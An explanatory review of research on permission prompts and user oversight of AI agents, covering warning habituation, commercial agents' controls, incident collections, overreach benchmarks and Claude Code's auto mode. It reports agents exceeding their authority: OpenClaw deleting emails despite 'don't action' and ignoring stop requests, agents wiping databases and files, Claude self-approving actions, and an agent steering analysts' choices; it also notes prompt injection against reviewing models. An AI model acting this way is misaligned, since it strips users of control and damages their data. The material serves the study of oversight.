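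The second experiment by Vance and colleagues was closer to ordinary life than looking at 260 images a day in a scanner, where people risked nothing by ignoring a warning. For three weeks, 102 students chose and installed apps on their own phones from what they believed was an independent app store. Each weekday they saw about five permission warnings, and some included one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card or deleting photos. The researchers had told the students to reject any app with one of these permissions, warned that they might otherwise lose course credit, and tested them on the four permissions beforehand.

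At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, the rate fell to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warnings changed. The students knew from the beginning which permissions to refuse, so a lack of understanding can't easily explain the decline.

In the researchers' statistical model, a small effect accumulates. For warnings that didn't change, each further warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 0.973. Students saw 71 warnings on average, and 0.973⁷¹ is about 0.14, so odds that began at 8 to 1 would end near 1.1 to 1, a rejection rate of just over half. A day's rest roughly doubled the odds of rejection, but that estimate is imprecise.

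Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a seemingly dangerous app, because the researchers had checked that every app was safe, and some students may have concluded that the warnings were empty. But students in both groups could have concluded this, so it doesn't easily explain why changing the warnings' appearance preserved 21 percentage points.

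The benefit lasted all three weeks, but the rate was still falling, and the experiment can't show what happens after three months. It also took 16 designs, and each student's set changed every four days. An agent's maker could copy this by varying the look of a prompt while keeping the buttons and their meanings the same. Some unfamiliarity in appearance seems useful, as long as users don't also have to work out what the control does.

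### Facebook's settings, with and without practice

None of these studies directly compared people who knew a control with people who didn't. Paul, Puscher and Strufe came closer in *Improving the Usability of Privacy Settings in Facebook* (2011). They gave 20 students tasks such as finding out who could see a birthday, or hiding a photo album from one friend. Each student used both Facebook's own settings and their redesign, in random order. About two thirds used Facebook, and the rest belonged only to other social networks.

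Facebook users did better than non-users on almost all the tasks, so practice helped. Non-users solved 70% of the tasks with Facebook's own settings and 90% with the redesign. There were only about seven non-users, so the difference comes from roughly a dozen task attempts, and the researchers were testing their own design. The non-users also knew other social networks, so complete beginners might have done worse.

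Most of the students already used Facebook, but only 30% of the whole group could work out from its settings who could see a person's home town, which Facebook controlled from a separate, less obvious page. All of them could with the redesign, which placed the controls beside each item on the profile and coloured the item to show who could see it, from red for nobody to green for everyone. The students usually did better with the redesign than with Facebook's own settings, even though the redesign was new to all of them.

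Its weak point was the blue setting for "selected friends", which opened a window with three columns. Only 70% of the students could read an existing setting of this kind, and some mistook the list of available friends for the list of chosen ones. Paul and colleagues report no further problems once students had chosen a setting themselves in the window. The colours may have helped students learn, because an item changed colour as soon as its setting changed. Android's permission list gave no such feedback, so someone who misread a permission and accepted it saw only the app they had wanted.

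## The controls commercial agents offer, and cases where they failed

A phone can easily enforce a permission because the permission's meaning is fixed. The maker of an agent has a harder job, because they have to turn a wish such as "don't spend more than €100 on travel" into a rule that software can check against a tool call that neither the maker nor the user foresaw. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for doing this and then tried out five commercial agents.

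### From a user's wish to a blocked action

Michael and Roesner sort the systems by how users specify permissions, how the software turns those permissions into a working rule, and how it enforces that rule while the agent runs.

A user might set the travel limit by typing a sentence, choosing from a menu such as "always", "once" and "never", or filling in a structured rule with a category and an amount. Six of the 21 systems accept ordinary sentences. Five predict suitable permissions from the task, so the user doesn't have to set any.

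A menu choice needs little translation into a rule the system can enforce. If the user writes a sentence instead, it usually needs more, and the model translating it has to determine whether, for example, "travel" includes airport parking. Ordinary code can then check a price against a limit of 100 and will give the same answer every time. A second model can apply vaguer rules, but its answers may vary, and it can be misled by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or an email. The system can also leave the decision to the user by showing a permission prompt.

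An error at any of these points looks the same from outside: the user has set €100 and the agent spends €140.

The 21 proposals have three main aims: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None achieves all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Being unable to change permissions probably matters most to beginners, whose first settings are largely guesses.

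### Trying the settings on five agents

Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents with fresh accounts in late May and early June 2026. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the permission to check whether the agent still had access.

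| Agent | What the user could set | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Claude sometimes approved an action itself under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to a folder | No way within the app to withdraw access from an old session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action | No way to approve in advance |
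| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | The agent acted freely in its remote browser |
| Codex (desktop) | Prompts, or automated review for a whole session | No way to choose automated review for some tools only |

ChatGPT's permission controls differed sharply between chat mode and agent mode. In chat mode, it asked before every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, according to an OpenAI help page, the model works in a browser on a remote computer, where it looks at screenshots, clicks buttons and fills in forms. Michael and Roesner could not set a permission policy for this browser, so they could not approve or deny what the agent did there. The agent could use Gmail without permission, although chat mode required it. Someone who expected agent mode to always ask first, as chat mode did, would have been wrong.

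OpenAI seems to have added choices for connected apps since then. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four answers to a permission prompt: refuse, allow once, allow this action and later low-risk ones, or, for some personal accounts, always allow. "Allow low-risk actions" should reduce the number of prompts, but the user has to accept someone else's idea of low risk. For example, the software may classify moving a meeting as low-risk when the change matters a great deal to the person who arranged it.

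Claude's "Needs approval" setting was a falsely familiar control. Claude created an email draft without asking even though the setting was on, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A model was apparently reviewing some actions and approving them on the user's behalf. Users could avoid this review only by blocking the tool.

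An unsent draft does little harm, and the reviewing model may well have been right that the user wanted one. But users who believe that "Needs approval" means the agent always asks will take the absence of a prompt as proof that nothing has happened.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was more transparent about its automated review, which had a visible setting and was off by default. But Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often left people to choose between constant prompts and a reviewing model they could barely see or control. They tested five agents from only two companies and couldn't inspect the code, so their walkthrough shows that these problems exist but not how common they are.

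### Can people be left out?

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Peiran Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed the controls in 21 deployed systems as of April 2026, using mostly public documentation. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or services the agent may reach. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 accepted written policies. They found no system that used a model to check each action against the user's original request, although researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

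They argue that people can't be removed from these decisions. Requests are often imprecise, and some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, where no model can find it. Hidden instructions that mislead an agent may also mislead the model reviewing it. A rule that the user states directly, such as "read only this folder", leaves much less to infer. They also treat the 21 systems as a natural experiment in which each company independently found that it needed people.

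That last argument is the weakest. The count records what companies ship, and a company may ship an approval box because it is cheap to build or shifts responsibility to the customer. The zero is also doubtful, because Michael and Roesner saw Claude approve an action, saying the user's request implied it. They also note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a model decides what to approve.

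The most serious objection to the argument is that models are improving quickly and may soon judge actions well enough by themselves. Peiran Wang and colleagues reply that a better model still lacks facts the user never gave it, and that using one model to guard another remains risky however capable both become. The point about missing facts is convincing, but it shows only that the user has to supply them at some stage, not that the user should answer every prompt. An imperfect reviewing model can still do better than a user who has stopped reading the prompts.

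Peiran Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They call current human participation "broken" because a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts. They overstate the parallel with browsers by writing that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings, well above the rates that Akhawe and Felt measured. They want models to filter out the easy cases, and one system they cite predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But a model that learns from tired users' clicks may approve whatever tired users would.

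### What Dots and Muse let people control

Most of the agents that Peiran Wang and colleagues name are tools for programmers, but OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, are for the general public.

A dot can keep working after its user has closed the app, for instance by watching an internet bill for price rises, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Dots also look for things to do. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. When an agent proposes an errand like this, the user has no request of their own to compare it with, as they would after asking for a ride, and has to decide on the spot whether they want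 it at all.

For purchases, OpenAI's release notes of 13 November describe Wallet. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. Most shoppers can judge these details without knowing anything about agents. The face scan is also familiar, so it is easy to use, but people may complete it without thinking. OpenAI warns that approving a payment doesn't confirm the order, so users still have to check for the merchant's confirmation. Wallet began with subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan in the United States, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it reached Plus subscribers there on 2 December.

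Muse lets people set more in advance. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users choose which apps it connects to and whether it may only read their email or also send it, and they can disconnect a service at any time. Muse asks before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. It also keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, so users who check it could catch a mistake before it happens.

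A separate agent called Sentinel controls what Muse may send to the internet. It allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action. Users can limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios they were wary of asking users about every small action, because people may start approving requests by reflex.

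These controls sensibly combine advance limits, automated review and occasional prompts. Meta's claim that Muse has "no learning curve" is harder to accept. Typing a request is easy, but few people have had to decide how long software may negotiate on their behalf.

The safeguards have also failed at least once. Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report from September 2026 that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which brought a buyer to his house. If Sentinel works as Meta describes, either it let the address through without asking the user, or the user approved something without noticing that it contained the address. A choice between "read" and "send" can't prevent this, because the harm came from what Muse disclosed.

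### An inbox deletion that a phone couldn't stop

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an AI agent on 23 February 2026, even though she knows far more about agents than most of their users do. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her account.

Yue had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox, which was much bigger, and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it has to shorten or drop material when a task grows too long. The software probably lost her instruction to wait when it did this.

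Yue repeatedly used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to her Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and end the program there. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Canwen Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The reply is poor evidence that the model still had the instruction in its context while it was deleting, because her question had just brought the instruction up again.

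Oversight first failed when the agent didn't show Yue the deletions for approval before making them. It failed most dramatically at the last step. Yue saw the deletions, understood them and didn't want them, but her refusal took effect only when she reached the computer. Her expertise couldn't make up for either failure.

Both controls she relied on were messages in a conversation. OpenClaw's software evidently didn't treat "stop" as an order to halt the program, although typing it looks like a familiar way to interrupt a chatbot. Nothing outside the model enforced the instruction to wait. If the agent had been able to read mail but not delete it, losing that instruction would have done no harm.

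### What users could know, see, stop and undo

Canwen Wang and colleagues include Yue's inbox among 695 incidents they used to classify failures between people and AI systems. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They narrowed these to 950 candidates by searching for agent products, the collections' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then checked the candidates against news reports and kept those in which a deployed system had failed in its interaction with someone. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 failure modes.

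They also separated low-autonomy incidents, in which the user took part in each of the system's contributions, from high-autonomy incidents, in which the system led while the user delegated, approved or watched. One incident can involve several failures, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
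| Source of information is unclear | 224 | 40 |
| Error goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| Agent's role is unclear | 88 | 25 |
| User can't easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| User sees the failure but has no time to act | 60 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 13 |
| User becomes dependent on the system | 54 | 5 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over fails | 42 | 17 |
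| No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |

Users often didn't know how far an agent would go in carrying out their request. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Others couldn't see what the agent was doing as it worked. While Claude Cowork tidied a desktop, its user couldn't tell which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

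An agent can do damage too quickly for even an attentive user to stop it. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Whether the user can undo the damage depends on what the agent leaves intact. Google's Antigravity deleted a drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing a booking system, then couldn't restore that person's place.

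Canwen Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. In the egg purchase, for example, an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list. But the researchers sorted past incidents and didn't run the same model under different settings, so they haven't tested how much the setup matters. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, which makes it hard to separate the effects of autonomy from those of other product changes.

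The collection is less specific to agents than its title suggests. Of its 695 incidents, 453 involved systems with low autonomy, many of them chatbots that only produced text. The researchers also checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which implies that they missed about 230 in all. Those 23 fitted the existing categories of failure, so the categories are more dependable than the counts.

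The clearest pattern is that users more often had no time to act when the agent was highly autonomous. This happened in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) but only six of the 453 others (1%). News coverage may exaggerate the gap, but its direction makes sense, because the more an agent does between messages, the more likely its user is to learn of a mistake only after it is complete.

### How often agents overreach

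Collections of incidents can't show how often agents go too far, because people don't report the errands that go well. Zhang, Li and colleagues, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, measured overreach directly in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026).

They began with 44 documented cases of overreach. For each, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one case, the agent may consult a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the user's account. They then expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent.

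The agents worked in a simulated environment where they could take either the permitted or the forbidden path. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 286 × 8 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Another model checked each run for the forbidden actions. A person judged 100 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 97.

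Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so protecting against attackers wouldn't solve the problem.

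Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overreach. They built their tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate on everyday errands may be much lower. But the judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it could have missed other kinds of overreach.

Each agent in the experiment could consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any overreach the agent proposed. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Asking may have prevented some overreaches, or agents may have asked more often on tasks where they were less likely to overreach anyway. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, effort and domain, but not for every difference between tasks.

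The simulated user was also a better supervisor than most people would be, since it never got tired or misread a request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has real people do the supervising. But even a perfect supervisor can refuse only what an agent asks to do. In about three quarters of the runs with an overreach, the agent finished the task without asking anything.

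## First-time users of Operator, Manus and OpenClaw

Unlike simulated users, people using an agent for the first time misread requests. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people in the United States try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

### An hour with a new agent

Operator and Manus each worked on its own computer, which the user could watch. Operator showed the screen in a preview inside an ordinary chat, while Manus showed it next to the conversation, along with a checklist and a detailed log of every action. In both, the user could press a "Take Over" button to use the mouse and keyboard, for example to log in to a website, and then hand control back.

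Participants had 20 minutes for each of two tasks. They planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their personal or professional development. They said aloud what they were thinking, and the interviewer asked what they believed was happening. The interviewer didn't explain the interface unless the agent seemed broken, so participants had nearly as little help as they would have had at home.

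The researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do, and most people completed them reasonably well. The researchers identified five barriers from the sessions and interviews.

| Barrier | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|
| Users don't know what the agent can do or needs from them | Some people sent only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole task |
| The agent presumes trust | While planning a holiday, it never asked whether the traveller wanted one bed or two |
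| The agent doesn't adapt to how people like to work | Someone who knew little about bats got slides with pictures of bats and hardly any text |
| Communicating with the agent is hard work | One person called its running reports "almost an overwhelming amount of information" |
| The agent doesn't recognise its own limits | Manus described courses that didn't exist |

People still liked the agents. On the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and Manus 90.6 for slides. Operator's lowest average was 69.8, for slides, where presentation websites often blocked it. Each average comes from only 9 to 13 people, and Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may have raised the scores. Some participants judged an agent favourably even after it had stopped working altogether, which suggests that high ratings are weak evidence of whether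 people would notice a problem.

### Controls that people misread, missed or avoided

The "Take Over" button caused the clearest misunderstanding. Operator couldn't make slides by itself, so it opened Google Slides and asked the user to take over and sign in. One participant had expected to see an outline and some designs before being asked to log in. Another complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Although the button was new, its label had a familiar meaning. Taking over a job ordinarily means finishing it, so people could reasonably think that Operator was asking them to make the slides. "Sign in to Google, then hand back" would probably have worked better.

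Manus let people send further instructions while it was working and displayed a message inviting them to do so. Some participants missed the message. Others saw it but hesitated because they feared that a new instruction would derail the agent or lose its progress. They knew how to send an instruction but not how it would affect the work under way. A more prominent message wouldn't have helped them, but telling them that the agent would keep its progress might have.

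Two participants asked for a way to interrupt the agent, one for "a pause button if it's going off the rails" and the other for a stop button to limit how long it worked on each request. Users may ask for such a button because it doesn't exist or because they haven't found it. They can't stop the agent in either case, but the designer has to add a button in the first and make it easier to find in the second.

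In the most worrying cases, people never looked for a control. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operating error, such as being blocked by a website's defences against bots. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise that it had failed. Some blamed the security settings on their own computer. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing", and put this down to their own ignorance. Another regretted not stepping in, because they could have got round the obstacle themselves. More experienced users might have known how long a normal pause lasts, but a plain "I'm stuck" message would have helped everyone.

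Users who mistakenly believe that their first instruction must be exactly right also have little reason to look for ways to correct the agent later. Several participants treated the first instruction this way, and one said you had to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect". Another participant wondered whether hiding the log would make the agent faster. Hiding it would keep the user from seeing the agent's work, probably without making the agent any faster.

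A study of this size is good for finding problems. If a misunderstanding affects one user in ten, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³¹) that at least one of 31 randomly chosen people will have it. The study is much worse for estimating how common a problem is, and its participants were mostly young and used to chatbots. The interviewer also asked about blockages as they happened, which may have drawn participants' attention to failures they would otherwise have missed.

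### The products have changed

Operator lasted only about half a year as a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced it in January, and a July update says that the company had merged it into ChatGPT as "agent mode". According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, users of agent mode could pause or stop it at any time, had to approve certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, and had to watch while it carried out sensitive tasks.

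According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, agent mode is also no longer available. Michael and Roesner could still test it in early June 2026, but the page now directs people to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks and to a separate cloud browser for some work on websites. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complains that Work opened LinkedIn but couldn't continue past the login because it had no way for the user to take over. This is only one complaint, and the cloud browser may meet that need.

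The freezes that Shome and colleagues saw may therefore no longer happen. The difficulty with "Take Over" is likely to recur wherever an agent needs someone to log in, because the user still has to understand what to do and when to hand back control. Frequent redesigns also force experienced users to learn new controls. Someone who learned Operator's controls in early 2025 has since had to learn agent mode and then its replacement.

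### An email nobody saw before it went out

Misunderstanding what an agent will do can matter more when the agent contacts other people. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. All the students had used ChatGPT, and 12 had used tools that act for their users, mostly "a few times", but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account.

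The tasks differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each one, students answered seven questions about the agent on a scale of 1 to 5, including how successful it was, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
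| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. Students wanted to give approval significantly more for this task than for any other, and they trusted the agent significantly less with it than with every other task except schedule planning. However, they rated the supervision it required at only 2.60 out of 5, which was not significantly different from the other tasks. They seem to have wanted to check the finished message once rather than watch the agent write it.

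The assignment check had the highest stakes, but it was the task where people least wanted to approve the agent's actions. Pochampally and colleagues take this as a sign that people care more about whether an action is irreversible and visible to others than about its stakes alone. But the agent only advised in this task, whereas it acted in the tasks being compared. It identified the right file and checked for missing materials without submitting the assignment, so the student could verify its work before doing anything irreversible.

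Only the email reached another person, so the experiment can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of being seen by others, or from the awkwardness of writing to a professor. The researchers acknowledge this and propose varying these features separately. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so some of the reaction may have been surprise at seeing the agent act on the outside world for the first time.

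### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction with an action the user wouldn't have authorised, even though the agent did it well. The user understands what the agent did and may think the result was fine, but objects that it went ahead without asking. This differs from disappointment with poor work and from what aviation researchers call automation surprise, in which pilots are confused by something the autopilot did correctly.

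In their written comments on the email task, all 20 students noted that OpenClaw had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student thought sending it without asking was risky, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". In the schedule-planning task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file as well as showing it to them. An extra file does little harm, but one student complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it.

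The idea is useful, but the email is a complicated example because the task was to write *and send* a message. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Sending the email was part of the task, so it wasn't overreach, but the student hadn't approved the exact wording, which didn't exist when they gave the instruction. Many errands also leave details unapproved. For example, a person who asks for a ride to the airport may still want to see the pickup time before the agent books it.

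The quality of the emails may also have contributed. Their average success rating of 3.70 was the lowest of the five tasks, so some students may have trusted the agent less because they didn't much like the message. The seven questions didn't ask about regret directly. The researchers inferred it from comments by students who were satisfied with the result but uncomfortable about the lack of permission.

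Students could have protected themselves by typing "show me the draft first". Before the tasks, 15 of the 20 had named security and unintended actions among their main concerns. Yet all 20 complained afterwards that the email had gone out without a check, so it seems that few, if any, had given an effective instruction to prevent this. They may have wrongly assumed that they would see the message before it was sent, as they do in an ordinary email program. A typed instruction would still have been a weak safeguard, as Yue found when the agent didn't follow hers.

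### Does knowing how a system works help people catch its errors?

Explaining how an agent works seems an obvious way to prevent the problems that wrong ideas about it cause. Rismani and colleagues partly tested this in their cover-letter experiment. One group watched a four-minute video that covered only how to use the writing assistant. The other group's nine-minute video also explained how a language model produces suggestions and how the software filters them. Everyone could then try the assistant and ask questions.

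People learned something from the longer video. Those who saw it averaged 6.1 on a seven-question quiz, while the others averaged 5.2. For example, 79% of those who saw it knew that the software filters suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21% of the others.

While writing, participants could press a key to see up to five suggested continuations. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five, so someone choosing at random would pick a flawed suggestion about 40% of the time. Of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, 14.6% were flawed, compared with 22.6% for the better-informed group. Both groups did better than chance, but the extra knowledge didn't help.

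Whether it did harm is less certain. The gap between 14.6% and 22.6% wasn't statistically significant. The better-informed group did accept significantly more flawed suggestions per word, equivalent to about 3.3 in a 300-word letter, compared with 1.8 for the other group. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The better-informed group also had fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), and neither difference was significant once the researchers adjusted for native language. The difference was reversed in an earlier pilot with eight people, where flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by the better-informed participants and 22% of those accepted by the rest.

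All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. Some avoided those suggestions, while others accepted them and corrected the text. The interviews suggest that noticing the errors wasn't the main difficulty. Knowing that software filters the suggestions doesn't help a user identify which one contains a misspelling.

Operator's users wouldn't have learned what "Take Over" meant from an explanation of language models. They didn't know what each control did or when to use it, which both groups in the writing experiment were taught. Teaching newcomers may therefore still help. The experiment suggests that a short lesson should cover the controls before the technology behind them, though none of these three studies tested that with an agent.

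### Beginners' problems and everyone's problems

None of the three studies compared newcomers with practised users on the same tasks, so they can't show how much of the trouble came from being new. Some of it probably had other causes. The Operator and Manus users were unsure how much detail to give, and several thought it would be quicker to start again than to get the agent to correct its work. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had much more practice but had run into both problems too, so practice may do little to help when a control works badly.

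Misreading "Take Over" looks more like a beginner's problem, because most people would learn what the button is for after one successful login. Delegation regret could decrease or increase with experience. A user may be glad to let the agent send the next email after 50 good ones, or may start checking every draft after one embarrassing message. Pochampally and colleagues suggest following people over time to find out. Giving new and experienced users the same tasks, with the same planted failures, would separate the effect of experience from that of the design.

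Such an experiment would also have to give people something to refuse. The students' 4.65 out of 5 shows that they strongly wanted to be asked for approval, but they gave that rating after a version of OpenClaw sent an email without a preview. They never had to judge a draft containing the wrong date or a private detail from their notes. Someone upset at not being asked may read the next request carefully or press "Send" as soon as it appears.

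## Approval prompts in the hands of practised developers

Software developers have answered more permission prompts from AI agents than any other group. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code required approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so a developer could get dozens of requests a day. Developers can also understand most of the commands. If people only need time to get used to a control, developers should be good at catching dangerous requests.

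Practised developers approve nearly every prompt. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which attributed the rate to "approval fatigue". By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An agent that mostly behaves well gets a high approval rate even from people who read every request, so neither figure shows that people had stopped reading the prompts. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a flawless reviewer approves 99%, which is more than these developers do. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

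By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of those users may have been working in an isolated environment where a mistake does little harm, but they weren't relying on prompts to catch mistakes.

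### One dangerous command in a routine session

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 developers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the developer approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

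The developers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side caught, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Developer approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
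| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Developers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks on every command would have raised the block rate from 89% to 89.6%.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habituation to security warnings seen in brain scans and the app-store experiment. But each developer saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

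Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because five out of six developers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, or failed to understand the command. They may not have cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs, just as participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings said they felt safe. The students in the app-store experiment, who knew in advance which permissions to refuse, started at 87%. The tasks were very different, but the contrast suggests that people do much better when they know what to look for.

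The setting also removed a person's main advantage over a reviewing model. Developers working on their own projects know what they asked for, which files matter and what they would never want deleted. The developers in this study had little information that the model lacked, because they were doing an assigned task in an unfamiliar environment. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people protect their own work, but it is strong evidence that a prompt alone doesn't make a professional stop and read.

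### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests for single actions. The plan rejections show that developers don't simply agree to whatever the agent proposes, whatever the flaws in the permission prompts.

A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole task, and the user can compare it with what they had in mind. It also comes before the agent starts, when rejecting it wastes little work. A command comes mid-task, and the user has to figure out both what it does and why the agent needs it. But plans may also be wrong more often than commands. We can't tell from the 39% whether users rejected the right plans, or from the 97% whether they approved the right commands.

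People who engage with an agent's proposals may still take most of their opinions from it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with a coding agent on a policy recommendation. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured at each of four points in the analysis. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

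Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and some analysts may have found its case persuasive. But the result is a reason not to treat rejected plans as proof of independent judgement, since a developer can send a plan back three times over its details without questioning the approach.

### What automated review catches and misses

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks. For most other actions, a second model reads the user's messages and the proposed tool call, then allows or blocks the action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain hidden instructions.

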